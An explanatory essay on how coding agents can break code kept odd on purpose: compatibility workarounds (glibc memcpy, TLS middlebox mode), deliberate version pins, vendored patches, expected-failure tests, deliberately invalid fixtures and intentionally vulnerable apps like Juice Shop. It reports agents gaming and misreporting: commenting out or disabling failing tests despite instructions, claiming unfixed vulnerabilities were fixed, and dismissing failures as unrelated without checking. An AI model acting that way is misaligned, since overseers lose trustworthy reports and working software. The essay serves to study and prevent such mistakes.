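The C function `memcpy` copies a block of memory. The C standard doesn't define what happens if the source and destination overlap, and programmers should use `memmove` in that case. But `memcpy` in glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, traditionally copied from the lowest address up, which happens to work when the destination starts before the source.

Suppose memory holds `ABCDE` and a program moves the last four letters one place to the left. Copying from the front gives `BCDEE`, with the four letters in the right order. Copying from the back first puts the E over the D, then copies that E over the C, and ends with `EEEEE`.

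In version 2.13, glibc introduced a faster `memcpy` that could copy from the back. Adobe's Flash plugin had been using `memcpy` for overlapping copies, and Launchpad's *Strange beeping sound when viewing flash video* records the odd noises users began to hear. Torvalds (2011), the creator of Linux, reported the change as a bug. He accepted that the old behaviour was "technically 'undefined'" but objected that the new one broke existing programs. Fedora's *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility* says the glibc developers were right to blame Flash, but that this did not help users.

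The developers solved this by treating old and new programs differently. A compiled program records which version of a library function it needs, so glibc could give old programs `memmove` under the name `memcpy` and new programs the fast version. Lu (2011), in *memcpy acts randomly (and differently) with overlapping areas*, liked this idea, and Drepper (2011), a glibc maintainer, replied that it was already the plan. An agent that didn't know about Flash could mistake the `memcpy` entry for old programs for a bug and switch it to the fast version.

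### Why the repository doesn't show the reason

The evidence that compatibility code is needed is often in another company's program, an old browser or a device that nobody on the project owns. For example, in one mode of TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that encrypts web connections, the two computers fill an obsolete field with 32 bytes and send an extra message. Thomson (2020), in *Prohibit TLS 1.3 middlebox compatibility mode*, explains that both are meaningless and that the receiving computer ignores them. They are there because of bugs in some middleboxes, devices such as firewalls that sit between the two computers. The IETF's 2026 edition of the standard still includes this mode.

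If an agent deleted the extra message, a test between a client and a server would still pass, because neither needs the message. Connections might fail only for people behind a faulty middlebox.

An agent that sees only the repository can remove such code through a series of reasonable steps. In an invented example, a shop's software sends orders to a warehouse company and labels each customer's address `adress` because the warehouse's old program looks for that spelling. A developer asks an agent to clean up the code that sends the orders.

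1. The agent notices that the rest of the project uses the spelling `address`.
2. It searches the repository for code that reads `adress` and finds none.
3. It checks the history and finds that the line came from a large commit with the message "add warehouse export".
4. It decides that the spelling is a typo, which is the usual explanation for a misspelled name.
5. It corrects the spelling, both in the code and in a test that expected the old one.
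6. It runs the tests, which all pass, and reports a small fix.

That night, the warehouse's program finds no addresses and rejects every order.

The agent relied too heavily on its search in step 2. Searching the repository can show that nothing calls a private function, but not whether another company reads the data it is sent. The agent could have first asked whether the behaviour was visible outside the repository. If it was, finding no use of it inside the repository is weak evidence that nothing depends on it. The agent also changed the test in step 5, which removed the only warning it might have had.

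No published study appears to have measured how often agents remove compatibility code in this way.

### Translation and large rewrites

An agent that translates a program into another language has to rewrite every line, so it could lose any workaround or bug that was kept on purpose. A reviewer can't spot a lost one by looking for changed lines, because every line is new.

Tests of code translation usually don't measure this risk. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 67,071 translations by eight models and counted a translation as successful if it ran without errors and gave the same output as the original in unit tests. A translation could therefore lose a compatibility quirk and still count as successful, unless a test covered that quirk.

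Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is a well-documented case of a large translation. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the process. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.) The project had several ways to preserve the old behaviour:

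- The agents wrote Rust that closely followed the structure of the Zig code, so that people could compare the two side by side. Sumner left most of the work of making it look like ordinary Rust until later.
- Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On each of three platforms, they made more than a million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.
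- Two agents reviewed each translated file against the original, and another applied their corrections.

In at least some reviews, the agents saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. This is a good way to find crashes, but a reviewer who can't see the old program is unlikely to notice that one of its quirks is missing.

Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed, but the rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. One involved UTF-16, a format that stores text in units of two bytes. If the text ended with a single leftover byte, the Zig version ignored it, but the Rust version crashed. Bun went back to ignoring the byte, though a strict programmer might prefer the crash, since a leftover byte suggests that the text is damaged.

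Another regression appeared only in release builds. The Zig code had an assertion (a check that something the program assumes is true) that also did essential work for the development server. Zig ran that work in every build. The agents translated the assertion to Rust's `debug_assert!`, which Rust leaves out of release builds, so the work was no longer done there.

The move to Rust also made one workaround unnecessary. Zig had used too much of the stack, a limited area of memory for running functions, so Bun's developers had split some very large functions into smaller ones. The Rust version used less of it. One test then failed because it was written for a parser that could not handle 25,000 nested tables, and the new parser could read them all. Somebody had to decide whether this change was welcome, since the test could only show that the behaviour had changed.

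When agents began writing long comments to excuse their own workarounds, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the agents stopped. That rule would be risky in other projects, because a good compatibility workaround may well need a paragraph to explain what is wrong with somebody else's program, which the code can't show.

Agents also change what code does when they rewrite single functions. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of functions from real projects and had four models rewrite them from a description. They kept the versions that passed the existing tests and did not already solve the next task. Then they gave an agent that task, once with the human-written functions and once with the agent-written ones. Agents usually did worse with the agent-written functions,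 by up to 13.1 percentage points.

Differences in how the functions handled bad input and errors explained part of the gap, while standard measures of complexity didn't explain it. For instance, the agent's version might quietly substitute an empty value where the human version raised an error. Among 405 cases where the agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, Patel and colleagues found that a difference of this kind multiplied the odds that it had succeeded with the human version by 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

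These differences tend to last. In 262 cases, only the human version worked and the agent's version differed from it in some way. The next agent left the difference unchanged in 85.9% of these cases, but a model acting as judge attributed the failed test to it in only 20.6%. Patel and colleagues also didn't ask whether the original behaviour was deliberate. But the functions had passed the same tests, so a compatibility quirk could easily disappear without those tests catching it.

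Releasing a rewrite gradually can catch some of what the tests miss. In *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a model to help change identification numbers from 32 to 64 bits. Each changed file had to compile and pass regression tests, and the model had to confirm that the change was necessary. The developers sometimes then released the changes slowly and watched for problems. If a rewrite has removed a workaround, a slow release limits how many people are affected before somebody notices.

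### When a workaround can go

Workarounds make code harder to change, and keeping dead ones has its own cost. A developer or agent can remove one safely after three steps:

1. Name the outside fault, including the program, the version and what goes wrong.
2. Reproduce it by switching off the workaround and running an affected version.
3. Run the same test on every version that the project still supports, and show that the fault no longer occurs on any of them.

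The second step is easy to skip, but the third depends on it. If the fault doesn't appear on a version known to have it, the test isn't triggering the fault, so a clean result on newer versions doesn't show that the fault was fixed.

In the warehouse example, a developer would send a correctly spelled test order to the old program and see it rejected, then send the same order to the current program and see it accepted. The developer would also check that no warehouse still runs the old program. An agent without access to either program can't do this, so it should keep the odd spelling and report what somebody needs to test.

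The Excel case shows that it is also necessary to check whether anyone has come to depend on the workaround itself. The table shows how these tests apply to the earlier cases.

| Odd code | Outside fault | When it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Excel's 29 February 1900 | The calendar in Lotus 1-2-3 | Probably never, because existing worksheets depend on it |
| Limit of 64 memory blocks | A game's table has only 64 places | When Windows no longer has to run the game, as on 64-bit versions, which can't run MS-DOS programs |
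| Old `memcpy` behaviour | Old programs copy overlapping memory | When glibc no longer has to support those programs |
| Extra TLS message | Bugs in some middleboxes | Already unnecessary in QUIC, a newer protocol that avoids those bugs, but not in ordinary TLS |
| Bun's split functions | Zig used too much of the stack | Since the move to Rust, if the larger functions also stay within the stack limit |

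Developers can make a workaround easier to remove by limiting it to the versions that need it. Microsoft's *Behind the scenes on how Windows 95 application compatibility patched broken programs* (2025) describes a patch for a faulty sound card driver. Windows applied the patch only if the driver was built for Windows 3.1 and its file was 23,792 bytes long. A corrected driver would probably have a different size, so Windows would not patch it. Before patching a program, Microsoft got the vendor's written permission and asked for a promise to fix the fault in the next version. In an ordinary project, developers could get much the same effect with a version check and a comment on when to remove the workaround.

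## Pinned old dependencies and patched copies of libraries

When a project uses an old version of a library, often nobody has got round to upgrading it, but sometimes a developer chose that version for a good reason. The two cases can look the same in the file that lists the versions.

### How projects choose library versions

Most libraries number their releases in three parts. In version 2.4.1, the major version is 2, the minor version is 4 and the patch version is 1. Under a common convention called semantic versioning, only a new major version may break programs that use the library. A Python project might list its dependencies like this:

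```
requests>=2.31
pandas>=2.2,<3
numpy==1.26.4
```

The first line is a version range that accepts `requests` 2.31 or newer. The second is a range with an upper bound that excludes pandas 3. The third is an exact pin.

These libraries have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies, which the file doesn't mention. A lockfile records the exact version of every package that the installer chose, including the transitive ones, so that the next installation gets the same set. A project can also vendor a library by keeping a copy in its own repository, where developers can change it.

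An exact pin doesn't show that anyone thought about the version. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) points out that by default, Maven, a packaging system for Java, uses exact pins, while npm, its JavaScript counterpart, uses ranges.

### Reasons to keep an old version

A developer may have any of these reasons for staying on an old release:

- **A later release breaks something.** Minor and patch releases aren't always safe either. Research cited by Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues (2026), in *VulnBump*, found breaking changes in 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases of Java libraries. Most programs don't use the parts that change, and a later study found that only 7.9% of the programs it sampled would actually break.
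- **The licence changed.** A company may be free to sell a product that contains version 4 of a library but not version 5. No test would detect the difference.
- **Results must be reproducible.** A research group may need the same numbers next year. Shopware's *Pin All NPM Dependencies to Exact Versions* gives a more everyday reason, which is that bugs are easier to track down when every developer and server runs the same code.
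- **The platform is old.** Version 3.20.3 of the Python library `filelock` needs Python 3.10, so a project that still supports Python 3.9 can't use it there.
- **The new release is not yet trusted.** In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and other popular npm packages. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, they were available for about two hours before npm removed them.

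Because of attacks like this, Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, now waits three days before proposing a new release. Security fixes skip the wait (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had already set a delay, most often seven days. Distrust of a new release normally fades within days, though, so it can't justify a pin for long.

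The main reason to upgrade is that old versions have known vulnerabilities. In 2017, attackers used a flaw in the Apache Struts library to steal data on more than 140 million people from the credit agency Equifax. A patch for the flaw had been available for over two months. Vikram and colleagues found that more than 60% of the projects using popular Maven libraries had released software with an older version of a library when a newer, supposedly compatible one was available. Moving to the latest minor or patch release would have reduced known vulnerabilities in 10% of cases and introduced new ones in 3%.

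These figures don't separate deliberate pins from neglected ones, but outdated versions are so common that most are probably neglected. A deliberately pinned version can also have a vulnerability. A team might then copy the security fix into the old version, which is one way projects end up with patched vendored libraries.

### Raising a pin to clear a build error

In an invented example, a research group pins a statistics library at `fitlib==2.4.1` because it used that version to calculate a published table. Version 3 handles missing values differently. A developer asks an agent to add charts to the group's reports.

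1. The agent adds a charting library that needs `fitlib` 3.0 or later.
2. The build stops with an error, because no version of `fitlib` meets both requirements.
3. The agent looks for a comment explaining the pin and finds none.
4. It raises the pin to 3.1 and has the package manager rebuild the lockfile.
5. One function has a new name in version 3, so the agent updates the code that calls it.
6. It runs the tests, which pass because they allow small differences in the results. It reports that it has added the charts and resolved a version conflict.

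The group can no longer reproduce its table. The error message was accurate, unlike the false accusations in CAVE-Bench, because the pin did conflict with the new library. But the agent could have kept the pin and resolved the conflict by choosing an older charting library or one that doesn't need `fitlib`.

Rebuilding the lockfile in step 4 is itself risky because it can change packages unrelated to the task. Pasiunaite and colleagues describe an agent that did this in two TypeScript projects. It pulled in newer type definitions that the projects' older compilers couldn't read, which caused six upgrades to fail.

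### Refreshing a vendored library

Pipenv, a tool for installing Python packages, has kept modified copies of several libraries in its repository. A README beside them, *Don't touch!*, lists the changes. One change is to pip-tools, which works out a compatible set of package versions in repeated rounds and gives up at a limit. Pipenv's developers raised the default limit from 10 rounds to 12.

Suppose a developer asked an agent to clear a security alert about this old copy of pip-tools, and the agent overlooked the README.

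1. The agent sees that the copy is several releases behind.
2. It downloads the current release and replaces the whole folder.
3. It runs the tests and the security scan, which both pass.
4. It reports that it has updated pip-tools.

If the new release still had the usual limit of 10, Pipenv would now fail on any project that needed 11 or 12 rounds. A test with a simple project wouldn't reveal this. A reviewer would probably miss it too, because the lost change would be one line among thousands and would look like part of the upgrade.

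Even an agent that read the README would have trouble upgrading the libraries safely. The README includes the reason Pipenv's developers changed pip, which was "to make it resolve deep extras links", but not which lines they changed. The only information it gives about another set of libraries is that they "are upgraded to... work".

### How agents handle versions in practice

Nobody seems to have counted how often agents make either of these mistakes. The available studies cover how often agents change dependencies, whether they choose safe versions, and how well they carry out requested upgrades.

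Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 33,596 pull requests (changes submitted for a project's maintainers to review) by agents. Of the 53,277 dependency changes in these pull requests, 45% were additions, 29.5% were removals and 25.5% were version updates. In a smaller set of pull requests by people, version updates made up 15.8% of the dependency changes.

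Agents chose vulnerable versions somewhat more often than people did. Of the 37,574 dependencies that agents added or updated, 2.46% had a vulnerability that was already public, compared with 1.64% of the 40,110 that people did. A patched version was available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect worse judgement.

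It's less clear how often agents add dependencies. Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked at 26,760 pull requests from the same collection and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency. They counted 2,128 new dependencies, 75% of which specified a version. The shares that Singla and colleagues report imply about 24,000 additions. Singla and colleagues' study covered more languages, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

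Agents often struggle with upgrades, even when upgrading is the whole task. Pasiunaite and colleagues tested 307 upgrades that would each remove known vulnerabilities from a real project. All three agents used Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the simplest method used no model and installed the version a security scanner recommended.

| Method | Removed the vulnerabilities | Kept the project working | Did both |
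|---|---|---|---|
| Install the recommended version | 62.2% | 64.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Code alone | 63.5% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Claude Code with the scanner | 83.7% | 92.8% | 77.5% |
| Snyk's own agent | 97.1% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

(Pasiunaite and colleagues work at Snyk, which makes the scanner and the agent that came first.)

Claude Code alone mostly failed by doing too little. In 70 of its 124 failures, it claimed to have fixed vulnerabilities that the scanner still found. In 15, the safe release needed a newer version of Python than the project used, so the agent applied the fix only for newer versions and left the project vulnerable. These are closer to missed fixes than to false fixes. Since every task called for an upgrade, the benchmark doesn't test whether agents would keep a pin that should stay.

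Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested harder upgrades in *Update from Hell*, all of which had required people to change the project's own code. The best of ten combinations of model and harness, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades, and all ten failed on 65. Newer models may do better. In 31.5% of the 1,262 failed runs, the agent's changes ran but produced the wrong behaviour. An agent that raises a pinned version to clear an error may therefore be taking on a much harder job than it was given.

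Passing the project's tests doesn't guarantee that an upgrade is safe. Luo and colleagues cite a case from September 2026 in which an automated upgrade at Spotify passed the existing safety checks and then failed in production.

### Advice to use the latest release

Current advice pushes agents towards new versions. In its sample instructions for AI coding assistants, OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, tells them to "prefer the latest stable release". It also tells them to specify version ranges or exact versions, but doesn't mention leaving an old pin alone.

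The advice has a sound basis, because models often write outdated version numbers from memory. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave agents 60 tasks that called for a feature without mentioning any dependency. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%). Many of these runs involved GitHub Actions, a system for automating builds and tests, where each model declared an outdated version in all 30 of its runs. Without those runs, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%.

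Sharma and colleagues released YUL with these results. It is a hook, a program that the harness runs before the agent's edits and commands. If the agent declares an outdated version, YUL blocks the edit and gives the agent the version to use. The agents then switched to the latest release in 39 of the 42 Opus runs where they had declared an outdated version, and in 52 of 54 such DeepSeek runs.

The rules have changed since an earlier version, which CHAINS (2026), the research project behind YUL, tested with version data from July 2026.

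| What the agent does | Earlier version | Version in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an exact pin on an old release, or changes a pin to one | Blocked | Blocked |
| Writes a range that excludes the latest release, such as `pandas<3` | Allowed | Blocked |
| Writes a range that includes the latest release | Allowed | Allowed |
| Runs an install command that names an old version | Allowed | Blocked |
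| Edits the file but leaves an old pin in it unchanged | Allowed | Apparently blocked |

The last row matters most for deliberate pins. The earlier version explicitly ignored dependencies that the agent hadn't touched. According to the paper, YUL checks every dependency in the file and approves the edit once all are up to date. The paper mentions no exception for existing pins. If YUL works as described, an agent that added one harmless line below `fitlib==2.4.1` would have to raise that pin before it could save the file. A team with deliberate pins should test this before installing YUL.

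An agent is unlikely to question the hook's feedback. Claude Code's system prompt includes an instruction to treat feedback from hooks as if it came from the user, so to the model a blocked edit looks like a user's request to upgrade.

The agents chose some of the outdated versions in the study deliberately. When a project had to run on Java 7, both agents usually chose an old release of Kotlin that still supported Java 7. In one run, Opus kept an older version for compatibility even after YUL objected, and Sharma and colleagues counted this among YUL's failures. Under the same scoring, they would have counted it as a success if an agent had abandoned a sound choice when blocked.

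Preferring the latest version also conflicts with the advice to wait. During the two hours when the malicious `chalk` release was available, YUL's rules would have rejected a pin on the last safe version and recommended the malicious one. Sharma and colleagues, however, see the delay as extra time in which projects run code with known flaws. GitHub's policy of waiting before adopting ordinary releases, but not security fixes, seems a better default for new dependencies. It doesn't help an agent decide whether to raise an existing pin, because that depends on why the pin is there.

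### Telling a deliberate pin from neglect

A reason written beside the pin is the clearest sign. For the research group, two lines would be enough:

```
# Version 3 treats missing values differently (issue 412).
# Keep until we replace the 2025 table.
fitlib==2.4.1
```

The comment also says when the pin can be removed. A linked issue makes this easier to check, because anyone can look up whether the problem still exists. *Characterizing and Mitigating Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Build Systems* (2021) describes a Java project that had overridden a build plugin's version, with a comment saying to remove the override once the plugin's developers had made a change. Somebody looked up the issue, found that it had been fixed, and reported that the project no longer needed the override.

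Software can do part of this work. *Wait For It* (2019) describes a way to find comments that mark code as on hold until a bug is fixed or a new version is released, and to extract the bug number or version from them. A script could then check regularly whether the fix or release was out.

An upper bound is weaker evidence. The range `pandas>=2.2,<3` suggests that somebody had a problem with version 3, or at least worried about one. But in the tests by CHAINS, Claude wrote this exact range for a new project after pandas 3 was out, apparently because it was relying on outdated information that version 2 was current. As agents write more dependency files, upper bounds will become less reliable as evidence of what anyone intended.

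Some projects pin dependencies deliberately but don't need a particular version. Shopware requires exact versions for all its npm dependencies, and an automatic check blocks any change that introduces a range. An agent can raise `1.2.3` to `1.2.4` there if the new version works, since the policy expects regular updates. Changing it to `^1.2.3` would violate the policy, because that range also accepts later minor and patch releases.

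### Keeping local patches to vendored libraries

A vendored library is easier to protect if the local changes are also stored outside it. pip's *Vendoring Policy* requires this for the libraries inside pip, Python's standard package installer. pip's developers must start from a published release, list its version in `vendor.txt`, describe any changes in a README, and keep each change as a separate patch file.

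With these records, an automatic check can rebuild the vendored copy:

1. Download the exact release listed in `vendor.txt`.
2. Apply the patch files.
3. Compare the result with the folder in the repository, and fail if anything differs.

This would catch an agent that replaced the folder without reapplying the patches, or one that "corrected" an odd line directly in the vendored code.

An upgrade then means changing the version in `vendor.txt` and rebuilding the folder. If a patch no longer applies, the rebuild stops and somebody has to find out why. The library's developers may have fixed the problem, in which case the patch can be dropped, or they may only have moved the code.

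The check has two gaps. An agent could delete a patch file and rebuild the folder without it, and the check would still pass, so a person should review any deleted patch. A patch can also apply cleanly to a new release but no longer work because the code around it has changed. For Pipenv, a test that needs 12 rounds to find a compatible set of packages would cover both cases.

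## Tests meant to fail, and files and programs meant to be broken

Some projects deliberately include a failing test, an unreadable data file or a security hole, any of which would usually need repair. The test may record a bug that nobody has fixed yet, the file may be used to check how a program handles bad data, and the security hole may be an exercise for students.

### Tests that fail or don't run on purpose

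In test-driven development, programmers write each test before the code that makes it pass. Beck's *Canon TDD* has the programmer list the behaviours the code should have and turn exactly one of them into a test. The programmer then changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass, tidies up if necessary, and moves on to the next behaviour. The time between writing the test and making it pass is called the red phase. The test should fail during this phase, because that shows it can detect the missing behaviour.

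The reason a test fails matters. In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) distinguish failures that expose the defect from failures caused by a test that doesn't compile or a fault in the test machine's setup.

Agents rarely go through a red phase themselves. Goel and colleagues examined 5,439 agent patches that edited tests. The agent saw a test fail before the fix and pass after it in only 8.7% of them, and wrote all the tests after finishing the necessary code in 52%.

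A test for a known bug may have to fail for much longer. In pytest, a widely used testing tool for Python, a developer can mark such a test `xfail` to show that it should fail for now. A test marked `skip` doesn't run at all. Developers use `skip` for tests that can't work in some settings, such as a Windows-only test on a Linux machine. The table is based on pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests*.

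| Marker | If the test would pass | If the test would fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Failure, and the suite fails |
| `skip` | Skipped without running | Skipped without running |
| `xfail` | XPASS (unexpected pass), but the suite still passes | XFAIL (expected failure), and the suite passes |
| `xfail(strict=True)` | Failure, and the suite fails | XFAIL, and the suite passes |

Ganssle (2021), in *How and why I use pytest's xfail*, recommends the strict version because few people will otherwise notice one unexpected pass among thousands of results. In strict mode, the suite fails as soon as somebody fixes the bug, even by accident, and keeps failing until somebody removes the marker. After that, the test will catch the bug if it returns.

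A strict expected-failure marker can make the test suite fail when a correct repair lets the marked test pass. An agent that doesn't understand the marker might conclude that its repair broke something and undo it.

### What is lost when an agent edits these tests

In an invented example, an online shop has a function that reads prices. It treats every comma as a thousands separator, so it reads the European price "1,50" as 150. A developer has recorded the bug in a test:

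```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, reason="Issue 88: decimal commas")
def test_decimal_comma():
    assert parse_price("1,50") == 1.5
```

Another developer then asks an agent to clean up the tests. The agent could do harm in several ways:

- **Removing the marker.** The test now fails, and so does the suite. To make it pass, the agent might change the expected value to 150, the number the function currently returns. Beck lists copying a computed value into a test as a mistake, because the test no longer provides an independent check. Here it would also make the bug a requirement, so anyone who later fixed the function would break the test.
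- **Implementing the feature too early.** The agent makes the function treat every comma as a decimal point. The test passes, but the function now reads "1,500" as 1.5. The developers may have left the issue open because they hadn't yet decided how to tell the two formats apart.
- **Deleting the test.** The suite passes both before and after, so the deletion looks harmless. But the project has lost its record of the bug, a way to check a future repair, and the alarm that would go off if somebody fixed the bug by accident.
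- **Changing `xfail` to `skip`.** The suite still passes, but the test no longer runs, so it can't show when the bug has gone.

In the red phase, an agent that implements the feature too early can also take a design decision away from the developer. According to Beck, programmers decide how other code will call the new behaviour mainly while writing the test. If the agent fills in the code before the test is finished, it may build on an interface the developer is still drafting.

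Some edits to an expected failure are real repairs. Ganssle describes a test that sets a variable `v` but then checks `w`, which doesn't exist. The test fails as expected, but it would keep failing after somebody fixed the bug, so nobody would learn of the fix. An agent that corrected the name and left the marker in place would improve the test. The developer could also have caught the mistake by adding `raises=ValueError` to the marker, which makes pytest report any other kind of error as an ordinary failure.

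Agents sometimes disable tests to get a passing result. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, an agent used at Google that suggests repairs when a developer's change makes tests fail. Developers applied its suggestions on 28,554 changes. But some of its other suggestions told the testing tool to ignore the test, commented the test out, or wrapped the check in code that hid the failure. Others reversed the developer's change. FlowAgent sometimes commented out tests or reversed changes despite clear instructions in its prompt not to, so Ziftci and colleagues are adding a separate step to catch this. These tests were not meant to fail, and FlowAgent used a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

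Agents don't seem to delete tests more often than people do, at least in work that maintainers accept. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of deleting a test were 23% to 49% lower when an agent had taken part. The study covered only merged pull requests, so it would have missed deletions that reviewers rejected.

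### Fixing expected failures and dismissing real ones

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, needed an agent to leave failing tests alone. They were building a benchmark from pairs of code changes where the second fixed a defect in the first. To confirm each defect was present, they had to see the second change's tests fail on the earlier code. So they copied these tests into earlier versions of each project and had an agent work out how to install what they needed to run.

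Much of the agent's prompt is about these failures, including the line "FAILING TESTS ARE EXPECTED AND ARE NOT YOUR PROBLEM". The prompt explains where the tests came from and describes a result of "4 failed, 128 passed" as a complete success. It tells the agent not to read or edit the source code, investigate failed assertions, or downgrade or pin a package to make a test pass. The agent should deal only with failures that stop the tests from running, such as a missing library.

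The warning about packages was probably the most important. Patel and colleagues rebuilt each project from the agent's list of installation commands, so an edit to the source code would have disappeared, but a downgraded package would have been on the list and could have changed which tests passed. The prompt shows that they took this risk seriously, but they don't report how often agents tried to fix the tests without these warnings.

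Other agents dismiss failures too readily. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. Each agent worked through 263 stages across 73 tasks. In 367 of the 2,630 stages, the agent stopped while its last test was still failing. In 321 of those (87.5%), it said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. It had run the same test on the stage's starting code to check this in only 23 of the 321.

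Some of these explanations may have been right. The new behaviour passed hidden tests in 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test, not far below the 52.7% for those that ended with a passing one. But the agents had rarely done the check needed to find out whether their explanations were right.

The two errors can coexist. FeatureArc's 87.5% covers only stages that ended with a failing test, so it leaves out any agent that kept changing the code or the tests until everything passed. The task probably matters too. An agent setting up a test environment may assume that a failing test is unfinished work, while one that has just built a feature may assume that it is someone else's responsibility, in both cases without checking what the failure means.

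An agent can find out in two steps:

1. Run the failing test on the code as it was before the agent's edits. If the test passes there, the edits probably caused the failure. A flaky test, which passes and fails at random, needs several runs.
2. If the test fails there too, look for a marker, a linked issue or an explanation in the project's history. The first step shows that the failure is old, but not whether anyone wants it.

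FlowAgent's harness does part of this without relying on the model. It skips tests that were already failing in the repository and tests known to be flaky, so the agent never receives them.

### Data files that have to stay broken

Programs need to handle bad input, so some of their test fixtures (the files and other data that tests use) are invalid on purpose. *Test Fixtures*, a README from the Riteway testing framework, lists several. One contains broken JSON and should cause a parsing error. Another contains correctly formed JSON with the wrong kind of content and should cause a validation error. An agent that repaired only the syntax of the first file could turn it into the second kind of fixture.

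Suppose a program loads user records, and `interrupted.json` imitates a download that stopped halfway:

```
{"name": "Ana", "age": 4
```

An agent notices that the closing brace is missing and adds it. What happens next depends on how the developer wrote the test. One version requires an error:

```python
def test_interrupted_file():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        load_user("interrupted.json")
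```

The repaired file loads without an error, so this test fails. The failure is useful if it leads the agent to restore the file, but the agent might instead decide the test is out of date and delete it.

Another version checks the error message:

```python
def test_interrupted_file():
    try:
        load_user("interrupted.json")
    except ValueError as error:
        assert "line 1" in str(error)
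```

The repaired file causes no error, so Python never reaches the `assert` line and the test passes without checking anything. If somebody later broke the program's handling of interrupted downloads, the test would still pass.

The first version can also pass for the wrong reason. If the agent removes the unfinished age and leaves `{"name": "Ana"}`, the file is valid JSON, but the loader may raise a `ValueError` because the age is missing. The test then checks for missing fields instead of interrupted downloads.

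Agents are unlikely to notice tests that have stopped checking anything. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, asked agents to find the tests that needed updating after a code change. The agents mostly ran the tests and reacted to failures. They did worst on tests that still passed but no longer properly checked the changed behaviour, with an average F1 score of about 36%. (F1 combines how many of the right tests an agent found with how many of its choices were right.)

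### Inputs where every byte matters

Some test files are deliberately made invalid by a single invisible character. Seriot (2016) describes `n_string_unescaped_tab.json`, one of more than 300 files for testing programs that read JSON. It contains an array with one string, consisting of a single tab character. The JSON standard requires programs to write a tab inside a string as `\t`, so a correct reader has to reject the file.

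The whole file is five bytes, shown here in hexadecimal, where `09` is the tab:

```
5b 22 09 22 5d
```

If an editor replaces the tab with a space, the byte `09` becomes `20`. The file is now valid and looks almost the same on screen. A correct reader accepts it, so the test fails and seems to show a bug in the reader. An agent might then make the reader stricter to get the test to pass, and the reader would start rejecting valid files.

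Formatters can do this damage without an agent deciding that the file is wrong. A formatter that must parse the JSON would probably stop with an error on this file. But a tool that only tidies whitespace may replace tabs, trim trailing spaces or add a final newline in every file it finds. An agent that runs such a tool on the whole project can change hundreds of fixtures with one command.

Exact bytes matter just as much in fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. According to LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation, this widely used tool adds an input to its stored collection, called a corpus, if the input makes the program run code that no earlier input had reached. If an input causes a crash, the tool saves it in a separate file. Another LLVM page explains that developers can rerun the corpus later to check that the program still handles every input.

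Suppose an image reader once crashed on a file whose header specified 255 bytes of text when only three followed. The developers fixed the crash and kept the file as a test. An agent later "corrects" the length in the header to three. The reader would handle the corrected file even if the old bug came back. The test checks only whether the reader crashes, so it can't reveal that the file has changed.

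Even adding a newline can spoil a test input. If a program crashes only when a file ends in the middle of a number, a final newline ends the number properly and hides the bug.

libFuzzer typically names a crashing input `crash-` followed by the SHA-1 hash of its contents. If the contents change, their hash no longer matches the filename, so a short script can detect the edit.

### Programs built to be attacked

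OWASP, a software security nonprofit, describes its Juice Shop project as "intentionally vulnerable in various ways". Juice Shop is a working online shop full of security holes, and students learn by attacking it. Each hole is a challenge, and a score board shows which ones a student has solved.

In an SQL injection attack, the attacker types database code into a form, such as the email field on a login page. A vulnerable program runs that code and may let the attacker in. The standard repair makes the database treat the input purely as text. This repair takes only a few lines and would be right in a real shop, but in Juice Shop it would make the challenge impossible to solve.

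OWASP's *Contribute to development* explains that the project's end-to-end tests, which use the shop through a browser as a student would, pass only when every challenge is solvable. A security fix that removes a challenge should therefore make them fail. However, the tests need Google Chrome and internet access, so an agent working in a container without these might run only the unit tests, see them pass and report a successful repair.

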